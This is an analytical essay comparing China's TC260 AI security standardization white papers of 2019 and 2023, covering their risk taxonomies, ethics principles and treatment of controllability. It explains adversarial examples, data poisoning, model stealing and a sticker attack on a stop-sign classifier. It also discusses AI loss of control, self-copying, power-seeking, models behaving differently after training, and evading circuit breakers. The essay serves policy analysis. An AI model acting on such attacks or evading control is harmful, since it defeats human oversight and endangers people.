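# China's AI Security Standardization White Papers of 2019 and 2023

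## What are these white papers, and what came before them?

A working group of TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, completed white papers in October 2019 and May 2023 on the risks of artificial intelligence and the technical standards China should write to address them. The first is TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). The second, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), has the same title in Chinese but is much shorter. Its list of drafters begins with Yao Xiangzhen (姚) and Shangguan Xiaoli (上官). Both papers list the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state think tank, first among the contributing institutions. CESI had already compiled a broader white paper on AI standardization in January 2018, with a few pages on safety, ethics and privacy.

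A standardization white paper is not binding. It surveys a technology, lists existing domestic and foreign standards, and recommends which ones to write next, so it is mainly useful to outsiders as a guide to what a committee plans to do. USITO's *TC260 Publishes Big Data Security White Paper* describes an earlier example. Twenty-eight TC260 members, including some foreign companies, drafted that paper, which listed standards on personal information and cross-border data as the next to be written. The closing chapter of the 2019 AI paper also consists of recommendations. AGORA reproduces it in *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024) and marks it as not enacted.

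The standards themselves carry more weight. The two main kinds of Chinese national standard are GB standards, which are mandatory, and GB/T standards, which are recommended. Industry bodies, local governments and associations also issue their own standards. Every published national standard in the 2023 paper's list of Chinese AI security standards has the GB/T prefix, so all of them are formally voluntary. A list of planned standards is still worth taking seriously, because the distinction between voluntary and mandatory is less clear in practice. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) wrote in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that standards serving domestic policy work more like regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even where they are not formally binding, and because they often supply detail that higher-level laws leave out.

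### The committee and the institute

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards agency. It does much of its work through specialised groups, which meet at a "standards week". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, counted six groups at the November 2023 meeting, covering cryptography, identification, security assessment, communications, security management and big data security. The committee was then called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, but by June 2024 it had replaced "information security" with "cybersecurity" in its name (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 Cybersecurity Standard Week in 2024*). Officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, attend the committee's meetings, and one of the regulator's deputy directors was on the programme of the opening session in March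 2026 (SESEC, 2026).

The Big Data Security Standards Special Working Group was responsible for both AI papers. TC260 set it up in 2016, and by October 2019 it had issued six national standards, all on data security or personal information. Despite this focus on data, Xu (2023), in *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023*, named it as the body responsible for AI security and safety standards and said it rarely adopts international standards. A different committee handles general AI standards, such as those for chips, terminology and model evaluation. SESEC (2024) listed one TC260 group on data and another on new technologies, but no longer one on big data.

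CESI was involved in all three white papers. It is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and is also known as the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute. Ding and colleagues called it the main player in standards for information and communications technology. It remains close to TC260, and in September 2025 it co-hosted the committee's standards week, which drew more than 900 Chinese participants, according to SESEC.

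### One word for safety and security

The Chinese titles of the 2019 and 2023 papers use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both security against attackers and safety from accidents. The translators of the 2019 paper thought "security" fit most of the text better and used it by default wherever the choice was debatable, according to their note on the website of CSET (2019), the Georgetown University centre that published the translation.

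The content mostly supports the translators who chose "security". The 2019 paper says that AI *anquan* is still part of cybersecurity, and it adapts its definition from China's Cybersecurity Law. The definition covers measures against attack, intrusion, interference, destruction and illegal use. It also covers accidents and requires stable and reliable operation, which an English-speaking engineer would probably call safety. Other translations also use "safety". Xu rendered the 2023 title as "White Paper on AI Safety and Security Standards", and the English version of the 2018 paper has a chapter on "safety" issues and a category of "security/ethics" standards. The change from "safety" in 2018 to "security" in 2019 therefore does not by itself indicate a change of subject.

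### The white paper of 2018

CESI posted the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* on its website on 24 January 2018. A department of the Standardization Administration guided the work. Ding and colleagues listed 30 contributing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Huawei, Tencent, SenseTime, IBM and Intel, and noted that there were no major civil society groups of the kind that lead such discussions in the United States. In April 2018 a Chinese delegation presented the paper in Beijing at the first meeting of SC 42, the new international subcommittee for AI standards. CESI later compiled another edition in this general series, the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*.

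Most of the 2018 paper is about industry. CESI (2018) held that China and the rest of the world were starting from roughly the same point in AI standards, and urged the country to "seize the commanding heights of standards innovation" before the opportunity passed. The paper lists some 200 existing, draft or proposed standards and identifies 23 as urgent. Section 3.3 covers safety, ethics and privacy, and takes up about three pages of a translation that runs to more than fifty. Ding (2018) translated the whole paper in *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’*.

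The section opens with the argument that AI can develop only if the public is confident that its benefits far outweigh its harms. On this view, safety is a condition for the industry's growth as well as a good in itself.

The safety part is the boldest of the three. The drafters consider AI's greatest feature to be its ability to operate automatically and correct itself without human intervention. Once started, a system makes decisions without further instructions. Those decisions may have unforeseen consequences for humanity, and the system's designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict its risks accurately.

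The drafters then compared AI with nuclear technology, which needs heavy infrastructure. AI needs only computers and the internet, so anyone with the skills can build it anywhere, and nobody can easily track the programs or control how far and how fast they spread. The drafters concluded that existing methods of technological control were inadequate and that regulators had to consider deeper ethical questions. This step is weak because, if the worry is that anyone can build a dangerous system unobserved, an ethical requirement will mostly reach developers who were already willing to be observed.

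The paper also says that a system's design goals should agree with the interests, ethics and morals of most people, because its initial settings influence the goals it pursues. This is meant to ensure that the system makes relatively safe decisions in different environments. Researchers elsewhere call this problem alignment. Ding's translation contains no method for achieving it or for finding out what most people's morals are. The part ends with a division of legal rights and duties among developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, and a call for China to promote common international rules, since national regulations differed and the relevant standards did not yet exist.

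The ethics part is based on two principles. Under the principle of human interests, the final goal of AI is human welfare, which the drafters took to include respect for human rights, benefit to the natural environment and a reduction in technological risk. They also warned of bias, using university admissions as an example. If past admissions data reflect discrimination against one sex, a machine learning system trained on them may deepen that discrimination with each round of calculation.

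The principle of liability asks for clear responsibility, both when people develop the technology and when they apply it. Two further requirements sit under it:

- Transparency applies to development. People should know how and why a system reached a particular decision, because otherwise they cannot say who is liable for it. The drafters extended this to the sources of data, and to the hazards that arise when several AI systems work together.
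- Consistency of rights and responsibilities applies to use. Companies should keep proper records of business data, and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their commercial applications. In return they may protect their core parameters as intellectual property or trade secrets.

Ding and colleagues counted these as four separate principles, though the text places the last two under liability. The drafters acknowledged that little of this was happening. They wrote that neither business nor government fully matched rights with responsibilities in practice, that engineers tended to ignore ethical issues, and that trade secrecy and transparency were out of balance.

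On privacy, the paper argues that consent no longer protects people as it was meant to. A person may agree to hand over certain data, but AI can infer private facts from public information, or use one person's online behaviour and relationships to learn about friends, relatives and colleagues who never consented. The paper calls for direct rules on how organisations collect and use data, practical procedures for developers, and controls on any use of AI that could derive more than people had consented to disclose. It also suggests an "algorithmic agent", software that would manage a person's permissions and refusals in different situations.

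This part also covers the government's use of AI, which makes it easier for the state to gather and use citizens' data. The white paper says this should improve public services, but it also calls for sufficient attention to the harm that departments and individual officials could do by misusing the data. This warning is notable in a paper prepared under the guidance of a state agency, although the paper offers no specific safeguard.

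### The editions of 2019 and 2023

The 2019 white paper is devoted to AI security, whereas the 2018 paper had only a few pages on safety and ethics. The 2019 paper opens by citing Xi Jinping, who had told a Politburo study session that China must watch for the potential risks of AI and keep the technology secure, reliable and under control. It also cites the State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set national goals for AI and called for standards on subjects including cybersecurity and privacy protection. Much of the white paper's material came from a research project on AI security standards that TC260 had begun in 2018.

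That research had found no official Chinese standard for the security of AI itself, as TC260 acknowledged. China did have security standards for some uses of AI and for the data behind them, such as a 2007 standard on iris recognition, and a project on smart door locks was under way. The drafters used the 2018 white paper's division of AI into modules to help work out where standards were needed.

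The 2019 paper is dated October, and CESI posted it on 1 November. The formal release came on 27 December, during a TC260 meeting week (SESEC, 2020). Twenty-nine institutions contributed, including Tsinghua, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. The paper has chapters on the state of AI, regulation, risks and a proposed system of standards, followed by recommendations. In an appendix, nine contributors, including IBM, present their own security work.

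The second edition has 20 contributing institutions. Eleven of them also worked on the first, if related companies such as Tencent and Tencent Cloud count as one, and Shangguan Xiaoli was among the first edition's authors too. The new contributors include the AI company SenseTime, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The second edition omits the first's company case studies. It has 23 numbered pages, the last five of which list standards, while the references in the English translation of the 2019 edition start on page 58. The difference is large even allowing for Chinese taking less room than English.

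Generative AI was the reason for a new edition. In 2019 the drafters had described AI as in its infancy, with specialised systems that lacked autonomy and could not really reason their way to a decision. By May 2023 姚 and colleagues were describing models with tens of billions of parameters, whose near-human abilities had led people to believe that general AI might be coming. They wrote that AI could now pass the strictest human examinations, produce convincing fake photographs and chat without being recognised as a machine, and they thought that traditional approaches to security needed another look. Their introduction names three areas of new risk from these systems: personal information, data, and "ideological security" online, meaning the protection of officially accepted political and social values.

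In April 2023, a month before the date on the paper, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI services. 姚 and colleagues wanted standards that would help implement those rules.

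## Which risks do the two papers identify, and how do they sort them?

In 2019 TC260 defined an AI security risk as the possibility that a threat exploits a vulnerability in an AI asset, and so causes a security incident or affects the parties concerned. This is the usual way to think about risk in information security. The AI assets are data, algorithm models, infrastructure, products and services, and industry applications.

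The risk chapter of the 2019 white paper follows the definition and has three layers: attacks on AI, "hidden dangers" (weaknesses in the assets), and impacts on the country, society and individuals.

### Attacks

AI systems face ordinary cyberattacks, such as a flood of requests that stops a service from working. The drafters added four types of attack aimed at AI in particular, mostly at machine learning, and described what each damages: confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot get at data and models), integrity (nobody has tampered with them) or availability (they work when needed).

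- An adversarial example is an input with small changes, usually too subtle for a person to notice, that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Attackers use such inputs to pass as someone else in face or speech recognition, or to get spam and malicious PDF files past a filter. The drafters thought these attacks could strike in training, testing or inference (when the trained model is in use). They damage the model's integrity and availability but leave the training data intact.
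- Data poisoning puts carefully made abnormal data into the training set, so that the model makes errors under certain conditions. It strikes in training and damages the integrity of the data and the availability of the model. The attacker needs access to the training data, so the most exposed systems are those that keep learning from new data, such as recommendation systems and spam filters.
- Model stealing happens at inference. An attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the replies, or works backwards from the replies to the model's parameters and training data. If the model sits on a phone, ordinary reverse engineering may be enough to recover its files. The damage is to confidentiality and privacy.
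- Attacks on the AI system itself go after the software and hardware around the model. An attacker may hijack the order in which a program runs its instructions, or impersonate a hardware accelerator. All three properties are at risk. The drafters did not assign these attacks to a stage, but their examples include both skipped inference and invalid training.

This list closely matches one in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), an international technical report that the 2019 white paper cited in draft, so the list is not really a Chinese invention. ISO/IEC lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing and "hardware-focused threats to confidentiality and integrity".

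Some of the sorting is untidy. Placing adversarial examples in the training stage is odd, because tampering with training data is already labeled poisoning.

### The altered road sign

One example spans all three layers. TC260 cited research in which a slightly modified "parking sign" (in the English translation) was misclassified as a speed limit sign. The sign was evidently a stop sign, since Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used one in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

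The team wanted black and white stickers that would make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a "Speed Limit 45" sign. Their algorithm searched for a pattern that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer on average across photographs taken from many distances and angles. It also kept the pattern small, confined it to patches that looked like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

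The stickers worked in every laboratory photograph. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the attackers' chosen answer in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

In the 2019 paper's terms, the asset is the algorithm model inside a self-driving car. The attack is an adversarial example, which is used at inference and damages the model's integrity. The hidden danger is the model's poor robustness, meaning that a small disturbance can make it fail. The incident is a car that fails to stop, and the main impact is on personal safety. The attack can also involve stealing the model. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers they attacked, and they argued that a real attacker could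 get a close approximation by extracting the model from a vehicle.

However, the drafters overstated the result by writing that the sign fooled a real-time "target detection system", which has to find the sign in a scene before reading it. The team had attacked only classifiers, which they had built themselves, using images they cropped by hand. With a partly random crop, the attack's average success rate against the first classifier fell to 70%. Detectors were harder to fool at the time, as the title of *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) indicates. Eykholt and colleagues reported in separate work that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

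### Hidden dangers

The second layer has five parts: algorithm models, data and privacy, infrastructure, applications, and abuse.

The part on models opens with a trade-off. More accurate models, the drafters wrote, are generally less robust to adversarial examples, and robustness is linearly related to the logarithm of the error rate. They credited this to Eykholt and colleagues, whose paper contains no such finding. It belongs to Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, who attacked 18 image classifiers and measured how much they had to change a picture before each model gave a wrong answer. For the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they found that

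distortion = a + b × log(classification error)

where distortion is the size of the change, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On one of their measures, halving the error rate reduces the necessary distortion by about 0.02. That is roughly 60% of the distortion needed to fool AlexNet, a 2012 model that was the most robust of the 18.

The mistake probably came from copying a paper by Su and colleagues. Its introduction has a sentence about the stop sign that is very close to TC260's, including the "real-time" system, and cites Eykholt and colleagues as reference 12. The 2019 white paper also lists Eykholt and colleagues as reference 12, but does not list Su and colleagues.

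The finding is real, so the mistake does not make the risk less credible. But the white paper states it too broadly. Su and colleagues fitted their line to only six of the 18 models, and one small model that was slightly more accurate than AlexNet was among the easiest to fool. They concluded that a model's architecture affects its robustness more than its size does.

The other model risks do not require an attacker. Training data may not cover the situations a model meets, and a change of light, angle or contrast can cause errors in a vision system. Bias can come from a designer's own views or from unrepresentative data, and learning may strengthen it. The drafters worried most about bias in crime evaluation, lending and hiring. They also described deep learning as a "black box", because a network with millions or billions of parameters is hard to explain.

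Data risks get the most detailed treatment, covering collection, use, storage, sharing and transfer. Many of them concern compliance with privacy rules. A company might make commercial use of data that was released only for research. Outsourced workers who label data can see the originals, and people have trouble withdrawing their data once a model has trained on it. The examples include a Swedish school fined 200,000 kronor in 2019 for recording attendance with facial recognition.

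They also included a Chinese case. In February 2019 SenseNets, a facial recognition company in Shenzhen, turned out to have exposed the data of more than 2.5 million people, mainly because its database had no password. Caixin Global's *Shenzhen Facial Recognition Firm Remains Silent After Major Data Leak Revealed* (2019) adds that the records included identity card numbers, photographs, addresses, employers and locations over the previous 24 hours. A Dutch foundation had discovered the problem the previous July and warned the company.

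The white paper reasonably lists this case under data storage, but that category covers only part of the problem. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the leak also revealed mass surveillance in Xinjiang, where tracking devices had saved more than six million locations in a day, with labels such as "mosque". A password would have kept outsiders from seeing this data, but it would not have stopped the tracking. The paper does list excessive data collection as a danger, but its examples are products that gather too much data in order to work better, such as cars that film their surroundings to avoid pedestrians.

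The infrastructure risks are closer to ordinary cybersecurity. Chinese security companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in software for building AI, including TensorFlow and Caffe. The infrastructure risks also include complex systems that have too many possible states to test, and systems that keep learning after deployment and may behave unpredictably. Applications inherit all these weaknesses and have others of their own. For example, an attacker with physical access to a smart speaker could take it apart and plant a back door in its memory chip to listen in.

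Abuse risks come from how people use AI. In 2017 criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to impersonate their victims' relatives. In 2018 a team at Northwest University built an AI tool that solves CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The team needed only 500 CAPTCHAs from the target to optimise the tool, which could then solve one within 0.05 seconds.

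In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Alibaba describes its defence against this kind of tool. The company shows users common-sense questions as pictures, and adds adversarial noise that people can read through but text recognition software cannot. Alibaba is thus using an attack from the first layer to protect against a danger in the second.

### Impacts, and where the scheme fits badly

The third layer covers five areas of impact: national security, social ethics, personal safety, cybersecurity and personal privacy. The last two get only a brief definition.

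TC260's list of national security risks includes weapons that recognise their own targets and messages that steer public opinion by using machine learning to tailor them to people's political leanings. TC260 also warned that using AI in intelligence analysis makes leaks of important state data more likely. The personal safety risks include medical devices and vehicles that fail or are attacked. They also include AI weapons, which TC260 said will gravely threaten people's safety and freedom if they are allowed to choose whom to kill. The social ethics risks include job losses and the question of who is liable when AI causes harm.

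The scheme suits attacks best. With the road sign, an engineer can see which asset is weak, how someone exploits it, and who gets hurt. The scheme is much less useful for analyzing harm from a system that works as its owner intended, such as a weapon that finds and kills its intended target or a factory robot that replaces a worker. Neither requires an attack or a vulnerability. These harms appear among the impacts, but the first two layers contain little that leads to them, so the analysis offers little help in preventing them.

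Abuse also fits the definition of risk poorly, because the criminals who cloned voices exploited their victims' trust, not a weakness in an AI asset. Including the case was sensible, but it stretched the definition.

### The six risks of 2023

The 2023 white paper has a flat list of six risks, on three pages. 姚 and colleagues gave a paragraph of reasoning for each.

The 2023 White Paper begins with leaks of user data. AI services commonly train on what users type in, sometimes without the users knowing. As models grow and development becomes more complicated, data can escape in more places and leaks are harder to spot. Chatbots make this worse because people lower their guard with them, and an employee looking for an answer at work may easily paste in a trade secret. The paper notes that some European countries had begun moving to ban applications such as ChatGPT.

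The next risk is that models are hard to explain. This had long kept AI out of areas such as court judgments and lending, and 姚 and colleagues thought models were getting harder to explain. Simplifying them had helped little in practice because they kept growing, and some researchers were trying to use AI to explain large models. There was also no agreed test for whether a model is explainable, and a standards committee cannot require a property without a way to measure it.

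The white paper argues that AI systems can be unreliable because their training data is finite. Developers can add varied examples, but they cannot list every abnormal situation in advance. Performance may therefore drop under interference or attack, sometimes badly enough to cause an accident. The white paper describes this as the main obstacle to wide use of self-driving cars and fully automated surgery.

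The 2023 white paper distinguished careless or improper use of AI from malicious use. The malicious cases it listed were fraud and extortion with fake video, images and audio, and the spread of sexual and violent material. In the cases of improper use, property managers had forced residents to use facial recognition at the entrances to housing compounds, and apps had shown people so much similar content that they ended up in "information cocoons". The technology may be working properly in both of these cases, so the 2023 list includes a kind of harm that the 2019 definition did not easily cover.

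The fifth risk is theft of models and data, which are worth stealing because they now take heavy investment and a lot of labour to produce. 姚 and colleagues named model stealing and membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They also mentioned theft through poor security where people label or store data. Theft mainly harms the developer, whereas leaks usually harm the user. The sixth risk is to ideological security online.

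| Subject | 2019 white paper | 2023 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Hidden danger, from collection to transfer | Separate risk, focused on training with user data |
| Explainability | Part of the dangers in algorithm models | Separate risk |
| Reliability | Part of the dangers in algorithm models | Separate risk |
| Misuse | Hidden danger | Separate risk |
| Theft of models and data | One of four attack types | Separate risk, with models and data as core assets |
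| Ideological security | Not named; influence on public opinion is an impact on national security | Separate risk |
| Other attacks on AI | Separate layer | Brief mention under reliability; some named in the chapter on standards |
| Infrastructure | Hidden danger | Flaws in open-source libraries, as a cause of leaks |
| Bias | Part of the dangers in algorithm models | No separate risk; fairness is a security attribute |
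| Weapons | Impact on national security and personal safety | Not among the risks |
| Jobs and inequality | Impact on social ethics | Not among the risks |
| Legal liability | Impact on social ethics | Not among the risks |

Most of the risks in the 2023 paper therefore also appear in the 2019 paper, in a different order. Chatbots changed the reasoning about user data more than they changed the category. Most of the omitted risks come from the 2019 paper's layer of impacts, including every risk related to weapons and work. The 2023 paper does not explain these omissions. Its shorter format may account for some of them, and a committee that writes technical standards can do little about unemployment. The omission of bias is harder to explain in that way, since the 2023 paper still lists fairness among the properties that AI should have. The 2023 paper also does not name data poisoning, one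 of the four attack types in the 2019 paper.

The 2023 paper dropped the layers, which made the list easier to read, but its six items are no longer the same kind of thing. Theft is an attack, poor explainability is a property of a model, and ideological security is an interest the state wants to protect. In the 2019 paper, a reader could follow the altered road sign from the attack to the injured pedestrian, but the 2023 paper puts self-driving cars under reliability, threats to personal safety under misuse, and adversarial examples only in a later chapter on the standards China needs.

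## What do they say about ethics and about losing control of AI?

The 2019 white paper has three "security principles": human orientation, parity of authority and responsibility, and classification. The first two come from the 2018 paper's principles of human interests and liability, which a national working group on AI standards repeated in an April 2019 report on ethical risk. TC260 summarised that report before writing its own version of the principles.

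TC260 renamed the principle of human interests "human orientation". Under this principle, AI should aim at human well-being and guarantee dignity, basic rights and freedoms. The 2018 drafters had also included benefit to the natural environment, but TC260 dropped it.

In 2019, the principle of liability became "parity of authority and responsibility". Under it, designers and operators should keep accurate records, make audits possible, limit negative effects and remedy harm. This is more practical than most ethical principles because an auditor can at least check whether the records exist. A very similar requirement covered companies using AI in 2018, but it was only one part of liability. Transparency, another part of liability in 2018, became a technical attribute, and TC260 said it does not necessarily mean disclosing source code or data.

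TC260 newly recommended classification, with standards that vary by the maturity of each AI technology and the security needs of each use. This is sensible advice for a standards committee, but it requires little of developers and has little to do with ethics.

### Work, companionship and the state

The 2019 paper's discussion of social ethics goes well beyond cybersecurity. TC260 expected robots to threaten labour-intensive and repetitive jobs. It acknowledged research questioning the fear of mass unemployment, but still thought AI would increase inequality in the long run, especially for people with little education.

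It also warned that a companion robot that analyses someone's personal data might meet that person's needs with "extreme consideration and obedience", and so reduce their need for other people.

The legal questions are about who is liable if AI misdiagnoses a patient or crashes a car, and how the law should separate the duties of designers and users from those of the system itself. TC260 also asked whether AI should have some rights as a legal subject. It left the answers to the authorities, academics and industry. The State Council's 2017 plan had already called for research on AI's legal status.

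The 2018 warning about government misuse of personal data has no equivalent in the 2019 paper's risk chapter or recommendations, or anywhere in the 2023 paper. Even where TC260 discussed intelligence analysis, it was concerned about the state's own data.

The 2019 paper covers personal data in much more detail than the 2018 one, so lack of space cannot explain the omission. The omission fits a wider pattern in China, where MERICS, a German institute that studies the country, found that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

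### What "controllability" means

TC260 also listed eight security attributes in 2019. It started with the traditional attributes of cybersecurity, among which it counted controllability, and added others for problems particular to AI. It included fairness to address bias, transparency to address black boxes, robustness to address flawed algorithms, and controllability to address abuse.

In 2023 姚 and colleagues took confidentiality, integrity, availability and resistance to attack for granted as ordinary cybersecurity, and defined five further attributes.

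| Attribute | 2019 white paper | 2023 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Three separate attributes | Part of ordinary cybersecurity |
| Controllability | People can control AI assets and so prevent abuse | Not an attribute |
| Robustness or reliability | The system keeps up its performance despite interference or harsh conditions | The system keeps working towards its set goals, with valid results, in adverse conditions |
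| Transparency | People can see the system's functions, components and processes | AI stays "visible and controllable" from design to deployment |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | People can understand how the model works |
| Fairness | Diverse design teams and representative data help avoid biased results | The model does not favour or discriminate against any person or group |
| Privacy | Protection of personal information | Protection of personal information and trade secrets |

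TC260 defined controllability as the ability to control AI assets so that AI is not abused, intentionally or unintentionally. This is narrower than the term suggests, because it covers abuse by people but not a system that does something its operators cannot stop when nobody has abused it.

TC260 added that controllability includes verifiability and predictability. Verifiability means that the system keeps records and people can test whether it works. TC260 did not define predictability, which is the part most relevant to loss of control because operators cannot easily prepare for behaviour they cannot predict.

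The chapter ends with a formal definition of AI security, which lists the attributes that security measures should guarantee. In the English translation, the list includes seven of the eight attributes and omits controllability. The drafters or translators may have left it out by mistake. TC260 gave no reason for the omission, and one missing word is weak evidence that its position changed.

The change is clearer in 2023. The word "controllable" (可控) is still in the definition of transparency, but the rest of that definition is about information. Users should be able to learn about a model's structure, parameters, inputs and outputs when necessary, so that people can audit and trace its development. The definition doesn't include a way to stop the model. 姚 and colleagues also wrote that explainable AI is easier for humans to manage and control, which treats control as a benefit of understanding.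 They listed controllability among the main concerns of international standards on trustworthy AI, so they knew that others treated it as a separate subject.

### Passages on control in the 2019 paper

Chinese writers have no settled definition of loss of control in AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In the glossary, the phrase can mean either that something no longer works according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. TC260's 2019 white paper touches on both senses, but in passages scattered under other headings.

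- In its discussion of black boxes, TC260 wrote that neural networks have "emergence" and "autonomy". Simple rules produce complex behaviour, and deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from data without a programmer's intervention. The 2018 drafters had started from a similar observation and reached unforeseen consequences for humanity. TC260 concluded only that such algorithms easily become black boxes.
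- Under infrastructure, the two sentences on systems that keep learning after deployment are the closest the paper comes to AI acting against its operators' wishes. TC260 thought that unsupervised learning might determine most of what these systems do.
- Under abuse, TC260 mentioned uses of AI that cause "uncontrollable security risks". Its examples are face swapping, forged handwriting, imitated voices and chatbots. What it thought hard to control was the range of uses that people would find for the technology.
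- On weapons, it described "killer bees", which use facial recognition and automatic controls to attack without human help. Here people would lose control because they had chosen to give it up.

AGORA's copy also includes a proposal for a monitoring system to prevent people from using AI illegally or for purposes other than the intended one.

TC260 had come across stronger ideas. Its survey of ethical codes includes the Asilomar principles, which researchers and others drew up at a California conference in 2017. TC260 listed "human control", "non-subversion" and "value alignment" among these principles but explained none of the three. It left out the Asilomar principles on longer-term issues, one of which calls for strict control of AI systems that can improve or copy themselves. The survey also includes a British parliamentary committee's view that AI should never have autonomous power to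 hurt, destroy or deceive people. TC260's account of foreign standards describes an IEEE project on fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems that malfunction but keep running.

TC260 also drew on a Chinese source, the eight principles for governing AI published in June 2019 by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), a committee of experts set up by the science ministry. One principle, headed "secure and controllable", calls for systems that people can audit, supervise and trace. Another, headed "agile governance", calls for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. TC260 reproduced only the headings of these two principles, which left out the reference to future AI.

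The drafters probably left loss of control out of the risk chapter because they did not think the problem was close. They considered the AI of 2019 specialised and lacking in autonomy, and they were writing standards for products such as smart door locks. That is a fair reason for giving loss of control a low priority, but a weaker one for omitting it from a chapter that covers companion robots and the legal rights of machines.

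### Alignment as a risk to ideological security

The 2018 drafters wanted an AI system's goals to agree with the morals of most people, but offered no method. By 2023 developers had a method, which 姚 and colleagues described. People write many sample conversations, and developers train the model further on them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers. The main model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. The stated aim is to align the model with complex human values so that its output is correct, useful and harmless.

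Later in the paper this method becomes a source of risk. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that looks only for the statistically best answer may not seem very human. People more readily accept one that has absorbed some human ideas about politics, ethics and morality.
2. Developers therefore add answers containing the views they consider correct to the training, and reinforce those views through reinforcement learning and other methods.
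3. Many political, ethical and moral questions have no answer that the whole world accepts. A model that suits the people of one region may be far from the views of people elsewhere.
4. If people use AI whose built-in views violate China's social consensus, public order and good customs, this may harm the country's ideological security online.

The drafters probably had American developers in mind. In the paper's policy chapter, they wrote that American companies build their country's laws, safety principles and mainstream values into their products. They said makers of generative AI do this with specially written training data, automatic filters on conversations, and hidden instructions that accompany each user's session.

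The second and third steps are sound. Somebody has to choose the sample answers and rank the alternatives, and on a question such as abortion or the limits of free speech, no choice is neutral. Even a government that isn't authoritarian could dislike its citizens getting moral advice from a system tuned by a few foreign companies. People in other countries could make the same argument against a Chinese model.

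The fourth step needs more support. 姚 and colleagues said that populations disagree but then wrote as though China had a single consensus, and they did not explain who decides what it is. If officials decide, a model could reflect the views of many Chinese users and still count as a threat. They also did not separate values from facts. A chatbot might offend because it expresses foreign moral views, or because it accurately describes an event that the authorities would rather not discuss, and these cases call for different responses.

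Values can also enter a model through its initial training text, which is full of opinions, so a model trained without human feedback could raise the same concern.

On the question of control, the biggest gap in the 2023 paper's argument is its assumption that training works. The paper warns of a model that has accurately learned the wrong country's values. A model might instead learn something its developers never intended, or give approved answers during training and behave differently later. Chinese developers would face this problem as much as American ones. The paper does not discuss it, though it describes the training method in which it could arise.

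### What TC260 wrote about control elsewhere

The committee gave more attention to control of AI in its other documents. On 5 January 2021, TC260 issued a guide to preventing ethical security risks in AI, aimed at those who research, design, make, deploy or use AI. The law firm Freshfields thought the guide's general principles were not new, but noted some specific advice, including failsafe mechanisms that let people intervene manually.

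SESEC's summary of the guide mentions risks to social values, individual rights and fairness, and the risk of blurred responsibility, but it does not mention loss of control. 中国电子信息产业发展研究院's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a set of slides from a think tank under the industry ministry, lists five categories of ethical risk. Four closely match SESEC's summary, and the fifth is 失控性风险, the risk of loss of control. The think tank may well have taken all five from the guide. If so, TC260 had named the risk more than two years before the 2023 white paper left it out.

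TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released in September 2024, explicitly lists the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Researchers can test whether a system copies itself, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system could escape control without it.

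The framework proposes few countermeasures against loss of control. TC260 put loss of control among the ethical risks and proposed two technical measures for the whole group. One is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which has nothing to do with control. The other is to equip AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. Elsewhere the framework calls for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, which could at least help regulators know where the most capable systems are.

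The framework's second version came out in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found it much more detailed on extreme risks. A new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI puts loss of control first and requires that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also has a fuller discussion of jobs, a topic the 2023 white paper had dropped.

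A circuit breaker is a real safeguard, and more specific than anything in the white papers. But it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system cannot get around the switch. A system that seeks power and copies itself, like the one the first framework described, might get around it.

China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also saw a change, calling it a "major leap" because the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, so it is better evidence of how the regulator wanted people to read the framework than of how companies would respond.

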